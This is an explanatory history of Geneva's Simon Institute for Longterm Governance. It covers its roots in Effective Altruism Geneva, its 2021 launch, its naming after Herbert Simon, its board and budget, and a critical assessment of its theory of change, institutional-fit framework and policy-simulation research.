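# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance: its founding in Geneva and early mission

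## The founders and Effective Altruism Geneva, 2014 to 2020

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works on international cooperation over frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021 with the broader aim of strengthening the multilateral system's capacity to reduce global catastrophic risks, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The institute still listed both men as co-directors in March 2026.

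Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, the people setting up an umbrella organisation in Oxford came up with the name in 2011. Many effective altruists, such as Seifert and Stauffer, are also longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority.

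That view leads them to worry about global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is worse still, since it threatens to end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Multilateral institutions are bodies through which many states act together, such as the United Nations or a treaty's conference of members. Longtermists are interested in them because no country can handle a pandemic or an arms race alone. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* acknowledges that this case depends on national and international governance being able to change the likelihood or severity of bad futures. Seifert and Stauffer spent most of the years before 2021 working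 out whether and how outsiders could help with that.

### From student group to association

Stauffer and Seifert (2021) recall in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* that they met in 2014 while studying international relations and founded Effective Altruism Geneva the next year. EA Switzerland's strategy for 2024 dates the founding to 13 October 2015. For about two years the group was a small local community that its organisers ran alongside their studies. Seifert gave up his degree in 2016 to professionalise and expand the group, and from July 2017 it was an association with full-time staff.

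The European Leadership Network's biographical note, *Konrad Seifert*, also credits Seifert with co-founding Effective Altruism Switzerland and turning it into a professional organisation with an annual budget of about half a million Swiss francs. The budget figure is undated, and the subjects of such notes usually supply the information themselves, so it is only a rough guide to the size the organisation reached. The organisation Seifert helped to build came out of a merger between the Geneva association and its Zurich counterpart, which had started in 2016, and the Geneva association remains its legal host. An earlier organisation in Basel, also called Effective Altruism Switzerland, dissolved on 15 December 2015, and the Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information* lists it among that foundation's predecessors.

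What the Geneva group did with its time is better documented. Konrad Seifert (2018), in *Local Community Building Funnel and Activities*, a post he wrote with his colleague Nora Ammann, described a "funnel" of three concentric circles:

- The public circle took in anyone interested. Its talks and themed evenings drew 15 to 30 people.
- Members had completed an introductory workshop with a six-hour curriculum, covering the movement's principles, how to compare causes, and careers. The organisers ran it as one long day or as three weekly sessions, for 10 to 16 people at a time. Two core members could also vouch for someone who knew the material already.
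- The core was for people who had completed a one-day advanced workshop on ethical decision-making and coordination. The organisers meant to invite only those who had made a good impression on at least two core members in private conversation.

People who moved closer to the core took on more responsibility and gained more access, for instance to the shared workspace or to a group in which core members worked on their own habits and skills. The organisers emphasised one-to-one meetings, which they thought were the best way to spot potential core members.

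When the post appeared on 9 August 2018, nobody had yet taken the advanced workshop. Seifert and Ammann wrote that most of their early attempts to widen the range of activities looked like a waste of time in hindsight, and they thought they would have learned faster by sticking to the funnel's core activities.

On 20 August 2018, Seifert told an organiser from Madison that the association had 83 members and a core of 15. He expected about 20 new people a quarter and perhaps 10 to 30 per cent of them to become actively involved, but said he had no data on how many stayed longer than a year. He also expected the core to grow two- to fourfold by the end of 2018, which would have meant 30 to 60 people.

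A reader asked in September 2019 how the forecast had turned out. Seifert replied on 22 February 2021, two and a half years after the first count. The core then had more than 30 members. Either the forecast was too high, or the group reached the bottom of the forecast range on time and then barely grew for two years. The first is more likely, because Seifert described the core as still growing. Turnover explains some of the shortfall, because 10 to 20 core members left each year and the group had to find 20 to 30 new ones to keep expanding.

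The two counts also measure slightly different things. In 2018 Seifert counted active people whom the team knew to have the relevant knowledge, because the workshop meant to define the core would first run the following week. By 2021 the team had replaced the workshops with a seminar series and a personal fellowship programme, and he was counting "heavily-involved individuals". All of these numbers come from the association itself. They indicate a small group with a committed centre, about what one would expect in a city where many people stay only a few years.

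### The working group on policymaking

A second EA Geneva post from 2018 helps to explain why a local association ended up producing a think tank. The Centre for Effective Altruism had just begun to award Community Building Grants, and its only metric for assessing recipients was the number of people they steered towards "priority roles". The Geneva team accepted this metric as sensible but argued that recruitment had little to do with community. They described a real community as a group of around 30 people who take care of each other and are bound by working together on something concrete. They therefore advised volunteer groups to look for a project they could pursue professionally. In the comments, the post's author went further and advised people with a lot of time to start on direct work, such as career coaching, before setting up a local group.

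The team based this mostly on experience. It pointed to Berkeley and Oxford, where effective altruist organisations seemed to have grown out of friends, couples and colleagues, but did not compare them with groups that had tried the same thing and failed. One reader remarked that if the post was meant to argue for putting more money into community building, it lacked supporting evidence.

Working groups were the part of the funnel that put this view into practice. The team wanted them to turn members' unused potential into reports and project proposals. Any member could suggest or join a group, but at least two core members had to lead it, with a detailed plan, goals and metrics. The leaders sent weekly updates and attended a monthly governance meeting. Seifert and Ammann also wanted an analysis of each group's downside risks, the chance that a well-meant project does harm.

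The association started its working groups properly in May 2018. EA Geneva's *Effective Altruism Geneva*, a listing on the discussion site LessWrong from about that time, mentions groups on policy strategy and AI safety, and an ambition to do policy research on existential risk from within Europe. The policy group is relevant because Stauffer and Seifert, when they announced their institute in March 2021, traced it to three years of research and network-building on "understanding and improving policymaking", done as a working group of the association. That dates the start of the work to spring 2018, which is consistent with the listing.

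The following year, the EA Meta Fund, which pooled donations for projects that support effective altruism itself, gave Effective Altruism Geneva $18,000 for the research. The grant was part of a $512,000 round for ten recipients, paid out on 8 March 2019. The largest grant, $170,000, went to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The payout report, EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), lists the researchers as Stauffer and Jan Pieter Snoeij and does not mention Seifert.

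The two were to study prioritisation in policymaking, or how officials decide what to deal with first, and find out which of the many existing models suit which circumstances. They were also to write a research agenda on improving policymaking "from an altruistic and scientific point of view", covering the existing evidence and open questions.

The managers gave five reasons:

- The literature on prioritisation was vast, and sorting out which models to use when looked promising.
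- They knew of no thorough, systematic account of policymaking and how to improve it. Such an account could guide research, career choices and funding.
- They had a good impression of the team, from their own dealings and from other people's feedback, and two people with a background in policy would work on the project full-time.
- One of the team would have a contract with the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, a body at the University of Geneva, and could test the agenda's hypotheses there.
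- The project was a one-off with an end date, so a speculative grant would teach the fund something at a limited cost.

These reasons cover only the case for the grant, because the managers chose not to publish the risks and reservations they had weighed for every grantee. They also called the grant speculative. The grant shows that informed people inside the movement thought the idea worth modest funding, but it was not a judgment of results, since the work had hardly begun.

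### What Stauffer brought, and what the research found

Seifert's strength was building an organisation, while Stauffer brought research skills and some involvement in policy. Stauffer studied international relations at the University of Geneva and computational mathematics at Johns Hopkins University, according to his profile on Manifund, a funding platform. In the 2021 announcement, the founders described his training in computational mathematics as complexity science, the study of systems in which many interacting parts produce results that nobody planned.

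He did forecasting research at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on evidence-based policymaking, and co-founded the Social Complexity Lab, which does quantitative research on social questions with governments and international organisations. He also became a senior officer at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which tries to connect scientists with the United Nations. He concluded from that job that academics inform policy debates more effectively when somebody acts as a go-between. Neither founder's published career history includes work as a diplomat or an international civil servant. They learned how such people work through Stauffer's jobs, their contacts in Geneva, and interviews.

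By 2020 the research had grown into a book manuscript. Stauffer presented one chapter as joint work with Seifert in *How to guard the guardians themselves*, a talk at the online conference EAGxVirtual 2020. They had begun about 18 months earlier, around the time of the grant, and planned a 50,000-word book in five chapters, titled *Long-term Political Decision-Making*. The last chapter was to be an agenda for research and practice, which is close to what the Meta Fund had paid for.

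The chapter in the talk dealt with a practical question: what actually helps policymakers to decide well? Stauffer's starting point was that they already have more information than they can use, so sending them more, even if it is accurate, will not necessarily improve their decisions. It might be better to help them select and process what they have. He and Seifert interviewed 30 technical officers, diplomats and policymakers, listed 12 strategies for doing this, and narrowed them to four:

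- Multi-criteria decision analysis is a formal procedure in which a group agrees on its criteria and then assesses every option against each of them.
- Serious games are simulations in which players make decisions and see the consequences quickly.
- Nudging means small changes to the way a choice is presented.
- Diversity in teams means mixing people by background, seniority or ethnicity.

They found 194 references and reviewed 111. They gave each strategy yes-or-no scores on whether it strengthens the known drivers of good group decisions, such as clear procedures and wide participation, and whether it suits politics, with its time pressure, moral disagreement and slow feedback. Decision analysis and serious games scored much higher than nudging and diversity, which scored poorly. The strength of the evidence was only "medium" for all four.

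The reliability of this ranking is doubtful. Stauffer said nudging scored low because none of the nudging studies they reviewed dealt with political decisions, but a lack of studies does not show that nudging fails in politics. He also acknowledged that the two had devised the scoring method themselves, for want of an earlier one, and that much of the literature was weak. Nor could they tell whether a better procedure leads to decisions that help more people, which is the most important gap for a longtermist.

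In the interviews, policymakers told Stauffer that everybody knew their decision processes needed work but nobody had time for it. When he pitched training to United Nations staff, they asked what evidence supported it. Some diplomats were less receptive and told him that nobody controls policymaking and the thing to do was network, a view he found a bit cynical.

Stauffer hoped to finish the manuscript by the end of summer 2020 and publish it by early 2021. But by March 2021 he and Seifert had put the book aside in favour of a series of working papers, and had moved the research out of the association into its own institute.

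## The launch in March 2021: the name, the city and the set-up

On 29 March 2021, Stauffer and Seifert announced their institute on the EA Forum. They wrote the post for effective altruists and potential donors, and built the institute's website for international policymakers, their first target audience. In the post, they therefore explained the reasons behind each major choice, described the benefits the movement could expect, such as career advice and introductions to officials, and asked for money. Nine people had commented on a draft, including Nora Ammann, Seifert's co-author from 2018.

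The founders announced the institute on the forum rather than in the press. Seifert explained in the comments that a big newspaper announcement for "international Geneva and beyond" would probably have drawn an overwhelming response and been more likely to harm the institute's standing. The choice was prudent for an organisation of two people, one of whom still had another job. As a result, the first public questions came from readers who mostly shared the founders' values.

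### Why Herbert Simon

In a footnote to the post, the founders introduced Herbert Simon (1916–2001) as a political scientist, cognitive psychologist, computer scientist and economist. They named the institute after him because his research represented much of the knowledge they were building on and hoped to add to. They singled out one idea, bounded rationality, which means that people decide with limited time, information and mental capacity. Simon won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1975. In 1978 he won the Nobel prize in economics for his pioneering research into how economic organisations make decisions, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978).

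In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the aims but kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what a little more spending would achieve on each side and shifted money until the returns were equal, but nobody could measure those returns. One man thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a place where children played with adult guidance, and each judged the budget by the goal he knew.

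Simon contrasted such people with the decision-maker of classical theory, who knows every option, can work out the consequences of each, knows for certain how much they will matter, and can compare them all on a single scale. Real people have to look for options and know the consequences only roughly. Simon proposed that they instead form an idea of how good an option needs to be and search until they find one that meets that standard. He called this "satisficing". With experience, people raise their standard where good options are plentiful and lower it where they are scarce.

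Suppose an official has until six o'clock to recommend her country's position on a new reporting rule for laboratories. She can't list every possible wording or predict how 190 governments would react to each, so she decides that the text must satisfy the health ministry, cost little and not offend a close ally. The third draft she reads meets these conditions, and she sends it off. A better one may exist, but she can't tell whether another hour of searching would be worthwhile, because that depends on drafts she hasn't seen. Anyone who wants to improve her decision has to work within those limits, for instance by getting better drafts to her earlier or by persuading her to add a condition about future generations.

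Simon also wrote about information overload in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. He argued that, just as a place with many rabbits is short of lettuce, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" among the people who receive it. Most of the burden of a report therefore falls on its readers. Simon concluded that a new unit in an organisation relieves its colleagues only if it handles more information for them than it sends them.

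The founders did not cite this essay in the announcement, but it is fairly safe to infer that it influenced their plan. They listed "the abundance of information" among the difficulties their training should help with. A year later, the Simon Institute described its surroundings as an "information-rich but time-scarce environment", again without mentioning Simon. Stauffer had started his 2020 talk from much the same observation. If the founders did adopt Simon's rule, it would be hard to follow, because every workshop and working paper of theirs would also use up officials' attention.

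The founders' explanation for naming the institute after Simon was about how people make decisions, not how far ahead they look. *Simon Institute*, a profile on the website of Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, goes further and credits him with a "vision of future-oriented policymaking". The other half of the name, long-term governance, was the founders' term for research and practice that bring the interests of future generations into policymaking. They considered it an important field to develop and expected that naming an institute after it would help to establish it.

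### Why Geneva

Stauffer and Seifert gave several strategic reasons for settling in Geneva. Many UN bodies and other international organisations have offices there, and diplomats come for key treaty meetings. Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, meet in the city, and one of the institute's first projects was a pandemic exercise for people who work on the convention. Almost all governments have diplomats in Geneva, so the founders expected what happened there to reach national capitals. They also valued the city's companies as participants in policymaking and as funders of public projects.

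The founders argued that more people attend policy events in Geneva each year than live there, and put the population at 300,000. They also wrote that local foundations held $17 billion, most of it tied to the area and almost impossible to obtain from elsewhere. They gave no source for either number, so both are best read as their own estimates.

Even if the $17 billion figure is right, little of that money may have been available to the institute. Foundations that have to spend locally may also have to fund local needs, which an institute for future generations everywhere does not clearly meet. In its account of its first year, the Simon Institute named no Geneva foundation among its funders, although it also received money from private donors it did not identify.

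Seifert and Stauffer also had personal reasons for choosing Geneva. They had lived there since 2014, knew people there, and had a stable life. Their local ties mattered for the work as well, because they planned to operate through personal contacts and small groups, and such contacts take years to build. But these ties make it hard to tell how much the strategic reasons counted, since two people with the same plan and friends in Vienna or Nairobi, where the UN also has large offices, could have listed similar reasons for choosing those cities.

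The founders answered the question "Why not Brussels?" by saying that they expected to support similar efforts there if the institute proved valuable, and that they were already in touch with people who connect science with EU policy. This doesn't explain why Geneva should come first. Their case for working with the UN and other worldwide bodies is a better explanation, since Brussels is mainly the place to influence the EU.

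The founders did not discuss New York, the more serious alternative to Geneva. They described Geneva as hosting "the heart of the UN" and as the most effective place to start for anyone who wanted to influence global coordination directly. That is defensible for technical work on a treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention. It is less convincing for the UN's general direction, because the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretary-General are all in New York. A year after the launch, the institute reported that its biggest opportunity was an invitation from the Secretary-General's office. Geneva was probably the right choice for these two founders, but they did not show that someone starting from scratch should choose it.

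### Longtermist, but not effective altruist

The founders put their longtermism in the institute's name and kept effective altruism out of its branding. They thought that concern for future generations was already respectable in policy circles, citing the UN's sustainability agenda and the EU's work on foresight, so they expected a focus on the long term to look rare but not "off-puttingly exotic". They also expected that stating their values openly would make it easier to explain themselves and find allies. They worried about value drift, in which an organisation gradually takes on projects that have little to do with its original purpose, and wanted the name to remind them of theirs.

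They gave three reasons for avoiding the effective altruist label: risk to reputation, politicisation, and conflict with the movement's other activities. They did not elaborate, but they were probably concerned that under a shared label, officials might hold the institute responsible for anything the movement did, and a blunder by the institute in front of diplomats could make policy work harder for other effective altruists.

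The two decisions are in some tension. If being open about values helps with communication and finding allies, so should being open about the movement from which the founders took those values and expected much of their support. One answer is that "future generations" already means something to a UN official, whereas "effective altruism" would need explaining and might sound like an invitation to join. The founders didn't hide the connection, though a diplomat who knew only the website could have missed it. The forum post was public, and donors were to give through Effective Altruism Geneva until the institute had non-profit status.

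The argument about value drift is the weakest. A name can remind people of their purpose, but longtermism is so broad that many projects would qualify, and the institute later narrowed its work to AI without changing its name.

By the Simon Institute's own account, the claim that policymakers would accept a longtermist institute held up better. In its first-year review, the institute said that its branding, along with its network and early work, had led important policymakers to approach it. But it also reported that talk of existential risk often put off officials who wanted to concentrate on progress, and that it preferred to work on risk in general partly to avoid looking "too partisan".

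The founders expected their low profile to limit any damage from the branding. They planned to make no policy recommendations and run no advocacy campaigns for the foreseeable future. They would run their training with established partners: Switzerland's diplomatic mission, the UN's training institute and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface.

### The board and the two-year trial

The governing board had six members:

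- Ralph Hertwig directed the Max Planck Institute's Centre for Adaptive Rationality, which studies how people make decisions under uncertainty.
- Konstantinos Katsikopoulos was head of research at the University of Southampton's Department of Decision Analytics and Risk.
- Igor Linkov was a senior science and technology manager at the US Army Corps of Engineers.
- Nicolas Seidler directed the Geneva Science-Policy Interface.
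- Catherine Rhodes was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.
- Martina Kunz was a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI.

The board was strong on decision science and risk, as one would expect of an institute named after Simon, but it included no serving diplomats or UN officials. A separate group of advisers covered diplomacy, ethics, evidence-informed policymaking, global catastrophic risks and computational modelling.

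This board was to decide whether the institute had succeeded or failed. Stauffer and Seifert gave themselves 24 months, until mid-March 2023, to expand their operations and produce first signs of impact. After at most a year and a half of work, they expected surveys and case studies to show five things:

- Policymakers were using insights and tools from the institute's training in their work.
- Policymakers had a better understanding of global catastrophic risks and longtermism.
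- Longtermists had a better understanding of international policymaking.
- Individuals had improved their career plans.
- The institute's research could pass academic peer review.

Aaron Gertler, who then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, called the post "a model" for announcing a new organisation. He was impressed by the short timeline and the commitment to review whether the institute should exist, but found some of the metrics "a bit fuzzy". He also asked what would happen if the board concluded the founders had missed their goals.

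Seifert replied on 2 April that the metrics were fuzzy because the institute had no baselines yet. It would establish them through its first pilots by the end of September 2021 and then collect data for a year. The board had full power to decide whether the institute would continue. Seifert quoted Hertwig as saying that the board's task was to find out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases", and added that the founders were unsure themselves. If the verdict was bad, the next steps would depend on the details of the board's conclusion.

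The founders settled who would decide but not what would count as failure. None of the five signs had a numerical threshold. Only peer review had a built-in outside judge, and the institute itself would gather the evidence on the other four. An organisation could also show all five signs without changing a single policy, which is perhaps fair for a two-year trial but makes the test easier to pass.

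The board's independence was also limited. The founders presented its members as "direct evidence of the strong network" they had built, and Stauffer worked at the organisation Seidler directed. Such people know the work well, but they may find it awkward to close the institute down. Many new charities offer less than this arrangement, but according to the Simon Institute, funders still worried during the first year that an organisation would be harder to shut down after a failure than a project by two individuals.

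### The first budget

Both founders had funding until the end of 2021, and they asked for between $113,000 and about $2 million more. The smaller sum would pay for roughly one full-time position and let them continue as they were until the end of 2022. The larger sum would let them plan two years ahead for a team of about seven. It came to about $143,000 per person per year, not far above the rate in the smaller budget, and also had to cover an office, events, travel and a reserve.

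They intended to start hiring once they could guarantee a year's salary, and hoped to add up to five full-time positions in the first year. They wanted people who shared their values and had a background in international policy, with skills in training, fundraising, operations or research. Full-time recruits needed previous experience in policymaking, and the first of them were to be equal to co-founders and able to work without supervision.

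One reader asked the founders to post some of their writing so that potential donors could judge it, and by early May they had shared drafts of two papers. On 1 July, Seifert reported that donors in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands could now make tax-deductible gifts through EA Funds, and that the institute still had "a lot of room for more funding". The $113,000 would have run out about ten weeks before the board was due to give its decision on the founders' trial period.

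## The original mission: better decisions about the long term in international institutions

The founders presented their mission as a theory of change, which is an organisation's stated chain of reasoning from its activities to the result it wants. The version that Stauffer and Seifert published at the launch had five steps:

1. The aim is for civilisation to flourish over the long term.
2. For that, humanity has to foresee and reduce global catastrophic risks, and build systems that can withstand shocks.
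3. Policymaking by governments and international organisations is the most influential way in which people deliberately coordinate around their values, so it is the means to use.
4. Policymaking needs four improvements: public narratives that include future generations, institutions that take their interests into account, agendas that cover extreme risks, and better decision-making.
5. The institute works on decision-making, in order to build the capacity for the other three improvements.

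Few people would dispute that a civilisation has to survive to flourish. The claim about policymaking is more debatable, because markets and inventions have also shaped the long-run future, often without anyone intending it. The founders' wording allows for this, since it covers only coordination that is explicit and driven by values. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, later argued that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals. Their argument gives governments a reason to care about the distant future, but it doesn't show that two founders in Geneva can persuade them to do so.

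Among other things, the founders wanted the UN's post-2030 development agenda to cover catastrophic risks other than climate change. On institutions, they pointed to the philosopher Tyler John. *Summary*, Harris's digest of a paper by John and William MacAskill, lists the pair's proposals, which include research institutes inside government, a futures assembly and posterity impact statements. For the founders, better decision-making meant paying more attention to ethics and evidence, understanding complex systems and unlikely but extreme risks, coping with uncertainty and urgency, and handling disagreement and groupthink.

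In the announcement, they did not explain how better decisions would lead to the other three improvements. Presumably, officials who understand extreme risks would put them on agendas and support reforms. But officials might also learn about a risk because it is already on their agenda. A year later, the Simon Institute wrote that intergovernmental agendas were one way to build understanding among policymakers. If so, starting with decision-making was reasonable for a small organisation, but it is not clear that the other improvements depended on it.

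### Do policymakers lack capacity or something else?

The choice rests on the assumption that policymakers most lack the capacity to use information, not information itself. That assumption follows naturally from Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality.

The founders' main evidence was more than 50 interviews with policymakers and researchers, which they said had led to the institute's design. Most of the policymakers they interviewed saw a need for support. This shows some demand, but people who agree to talk about improving policymaking are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are. Wanting help with decisions also doesn't show that future generations are off the agenda because policymakers lack skill. The institute interviewed another 28 experts for a training session at a UN forum in July 2021, and these interviews were about what policymakers saw as the obstacles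 to better risk management.

There are at least two other explanations for neglect of the long term, and the first is incentives. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues attribute short-term bias mainly to electoral cycles, political incentives and the difficulty of working out what future generations' interests are. Training might help with the last of these, but a minister who understands a risk may still leave it to her successor. The founders did say that they wanted to embed concern for future generations in "incentive structures", but a workshop can do little to change those. The second explanation is that people inside institutions may already want to raise long-term issues but be unable to do so. The founders reported that "inside activists" welcomed the institute because an outsider could start discussions that they could not, owing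 to internal politics or their careers.

The other explanation is that useful information was scarce. An official may well have too many reports but no usable proposal on engineered pathogens. Seifert commented under the announcement that longtermists had not yet fully worked out policy designs, and the institute's review of its first year described a consensus among them that robust policy ideas were lacking, above all at the international level.

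Some of the institute's later experience supports the assumption. It found that many policymakers understood probability distributions of risk even less well than it had expected, and that they asked why they should focus on unlikely events when so much that was already happening seemed dangerous. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) studied how officials in Britain, the US Congress, the UN and the EU perceive such risks. Someone who doubts that a risk is real, or thinks it is another department's job, has little use for a better method of analysing it. Capacity is probably one of several bottlenecks, and the founders' evidence did not show that it was the main one.

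### The case for multilateral work

Stauffer and Seifert's main argument for working with multilateral institutions was that reducing catastrophic risk is a global public good that also benefits later generations. People can enjoy a public good whether or not they helped to pay for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. Countries are therefore tempted to let others pay.

Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $20 billion of expected pandemic damage worldwide. A country that would have suffered 2 per cent of the damage would save only $400 million, so it won't fund the programme alone. If fifty such countries paid $20 million each, each would gain $380 million overall, but somebody has to organise the deal. Future generations would also benefit, but they can't contribute.

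The argument is weaker for large countries. A country that would have suffered a quarter of the damage saves $5 billion, so it should pay the whole cost out of self-interest. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to longtermism. If they are right, free-riding can't be the only reason rich countries spend so little. Poor decision-making is another plausible reason, which supports the founders' diagnosis. But those decisions would be made in national capitals, so someone who wanted to improve them might do better to start in Washington or London than in Geneva.

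The founders also argued that many risks arise between countries, as nuclear war does, or need a coordinated response, as pandemics do. This is a good reason to want cooperation but a weaker one to expect it from the UN, since governments can also cooperate directly. Nuño Sempere, who read the institute's first-year review, doubted that the UN mattered much.

They thought multilateral work would complement national efforts, which seemed "heavily constrained by concerns over national security". But governments have the same concerns in international meetings. Under Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, members must help a country endangered by a violation of the treaty only if the Security Council decides that this has happened, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto that decision.

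The founders also argued that longtermists had neglected international institutions. They said existing longtermist policy organisations worked on national policy in the United States or Britain and only marginally on the EU. That made an extra person at the UN more valuable, provided that others had overlooked the work rather than judged it unpromising. Plenty of other organisations already worked on biological weapons and disaster risk in Geneva, so the neglect was only among longtermists.

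It is harder to assess the founders' expectation that Geneva's diplomats would give them access to national governments. A convinced diplomat can pass ideas on to their government, but diplomats mostly carry out instructions from their capitals, so governments may well influence diplomats more than diplomats influence governments. The founders' argument about norms, standards and international law was stronger, because these shape national policy even where no treaty forces a government to act. On balance, the founders made a good case that somebody should try multilateral work, but a weaker case that it was better than national work.

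### How the plan differed from those of similar groups

Most of the organisations closest to the institute in outlook produced research. The founders listed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford among those that supplied information on catastrophic risks. The founders wanted to help policy networks use this information. By policy networks, they meant the officials, diplomats, researchers, lobbyists and campaigners who together shape a policy.

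Two British initiatives, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations and the think tank Alpenglow, were more similar to the institute. Both helped policymakers understand catastrophic risks, but at the national level. The institute would work internationally and also study how long-term governance functions. Other organisations, such as Chatham House in London, gave policymakers some of the same kinds of support but did not focus on the distant future.

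This division of labour made the institute dependent on the groups it set itself apart from. It could help officials use research only if those groups produced research worth using, so the shortage of finished proposals was a problem for the institute too.

### Three strands and one exercise

The founders divided the work into policy support, field-building and research. Policy support meant training for policy networks. Field-building meant bringing together international civil servants and researchers in Geneva who cared about the long term to share knowledge and contacts. For the research, the founders planned to combine existing studies, build formal models of policymaking and test tools in real policy settings.

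The pandemic exercise for the Biological Weapons Convention community shows how the institute meant to combine these strands. The institute designed a three-hour tabletop exercise on governing outbreaks of engineered pathogens, in which participants receive a scenario in stages and discuss what they would do at each one. In such a scenario, an unusual illness might appear in two countries, and the players might have to decide whether to share samples or close borders before they know whether the outbreak is natural.

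Playing through such a crisis gives participants practice in making decisions under uncertainty and time pressure. It also helps build the field, because a disarmament diplomat and a biosecurity researcher who have argued over a scenario for three hours may call each other later. Stauffer and Seifert's earlier review of ways to improve group decisions had rated serious games highly, and an exercise could in turn supply evidence on whether such games help real diplomats. That would require comparing players with similar officials who had not taken part, which is difficult when the community around one treaty is so small.

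This community had used the format before. *Emergency assistance*, by Nexon, Trapp and Zanders, describes a two-day exercise about Article VII at the UN's Geneva headquarters in November 2016. In February 2020, the Washington-based Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran one for senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference to find gaps in the world's ability to prevent and respond to a severe biological event. The Simon Institute put more emphasis on the players' own understanding and decision-making skills. Its three-hour exercise was also easier for diplomats to fit into their schedules than a two-day one, though it left less time to absorb the material.

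### Long-term institutional fit

The institute's first working paper, *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, introduced "long-term institutional fit" as a way to identify where current policymaking institutions most need to improve. The idea of fit comes from research on environmental governance, which examines whether an institution matches the problem it is supposed to manage. For example, a river authority that controls only half the river is a poor fit. The founders shared a draft of the paper in late April 2021.

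The paper named four dimensions of fit. Spatial, temporal and functional fit have established meanings in the environmental research, while representational fit is about whose interests count. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory illustrates all four:

- **Spatial fit** is the match between the area a problem affects and the area an institution covers. The virus could reach every continent within weeks, but the safety rules for the laboratory are those of one country.
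- **Temporal fit** is the match between the speed of a problem and the speed of the response. Biotechnology changes from year to year, whereas members of the Biological Weapons Convention normally review the treaty every five years. Once an outbreak starts, days matter. After a later exercise, NTI recommended that countries agree in advance on triggers for an early response.
- **Functional fit** is the match between the way parts of a problem are connected and the way institutions divide up the work. The escape involves laboratory safety, the trade in synthetic DNA, public health and, if anyone suspects an attack, arms control. Different bodies handle each of these. Bajema and Rezzonico (2021), in *Navigating the Complex Intersections of Diverse Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that multilateral institutions were not designed to adapt to new risks within their own fields, let alone to risks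 that cut across several.
- **Representational fit** is the match between the people a decision affects and the people whose interests it reflects. Those at risk from the virus include people in countries with no say over the laboratory, and everyone who would be born later if civilisation survived.

This is useful as a checklist. A reformer can see from it, for example, that adding members to the treaty wouldn't make it any faster. But it doesn't rank the gaps by priority, and the remedies can conflict. A body that included every country and a representative of future generations would have good spatial and representational fit, but it would probably take longer to agree on anything.

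The journal *Futures* rejected the paper. In the main text of its first-year review, the institute reported great interest and positive feedback from academics and practitioners, and said it was discussing the practical implications with the Swiss government. It mentioned the rejection only in the appendix, where it said that the reviewers' comments had been valuable and that a revision was under way.

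### A model of how policy changes

The institute had more success with a paper on how policy changes. *A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies* (Stauffer, Mengesha and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer simulation of people trying to influence one another over a single policy problem. Seifert was one of the paper's six authors. The paper starts from a pattern earlier researchers had found in public budgets, in which policy mostly changes in small steps and occasionally in large, sudden ones.

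Each simulated actor has an opinion between 0 and 1 and a place in a network. When its turn comes, it can try to connect with better-placed actors, adjust its mix of allies and opponents, or persuade a contact whose opinion is already fairly close to its own. Its chance of success depends on its political capital, which is the product of three numbers:

political capital = capability × support × centrality

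Capability is fixed for each actor. Support depends on how far the opinions of an actor's contacts are from its own, and is highest when they differ somewhat. Centrality reflects how often the actor lies on the shortest route between two others. Political capital is the product of these three numbers, so a very low value for any of them leaves the actor with almost no influence. A person with a capability of 0.8 and support of 1.5 has political capital of about 3.6 at the centre of the network, where centrality is close to 3. At the edge, where centrality is about 0.15, she has 0.18, a twentieth as much.

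In the simulation, coalitions formed, and a few actors accumulated most of the political capital. Their influence came in bursts, which the authors took to mean that influence depends more on opportunities than on clever strategy. They also simulated a "focusing event", such as a crisis that draws everyone's attention to the problem. For 200 steps, every actor was always active and could persuade people whose opinions were up to 0.2 away from its own, instead of 0.1. Opinions then converged faster, and the actors eventually reached a consensus.

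These results fit the founders' strategy of building contacts first and waiting for an opening, but they are weak evidence for it because much of the outcome follows from the model's assumptions. Two of the three components of political capital describe an actor's surroundings, so influence had to depend on those surroundings. Similarly, if a crisis makes people open to a wider range of opinions, they can be expected to agree sooner. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not validated the model empirically and that some of their settings were "somewhat arbitrary". They had also hypothesised that the model would produce sudden policy changes by itself, but it did not. Such changes seemed to need an outside shock or some other added condition.

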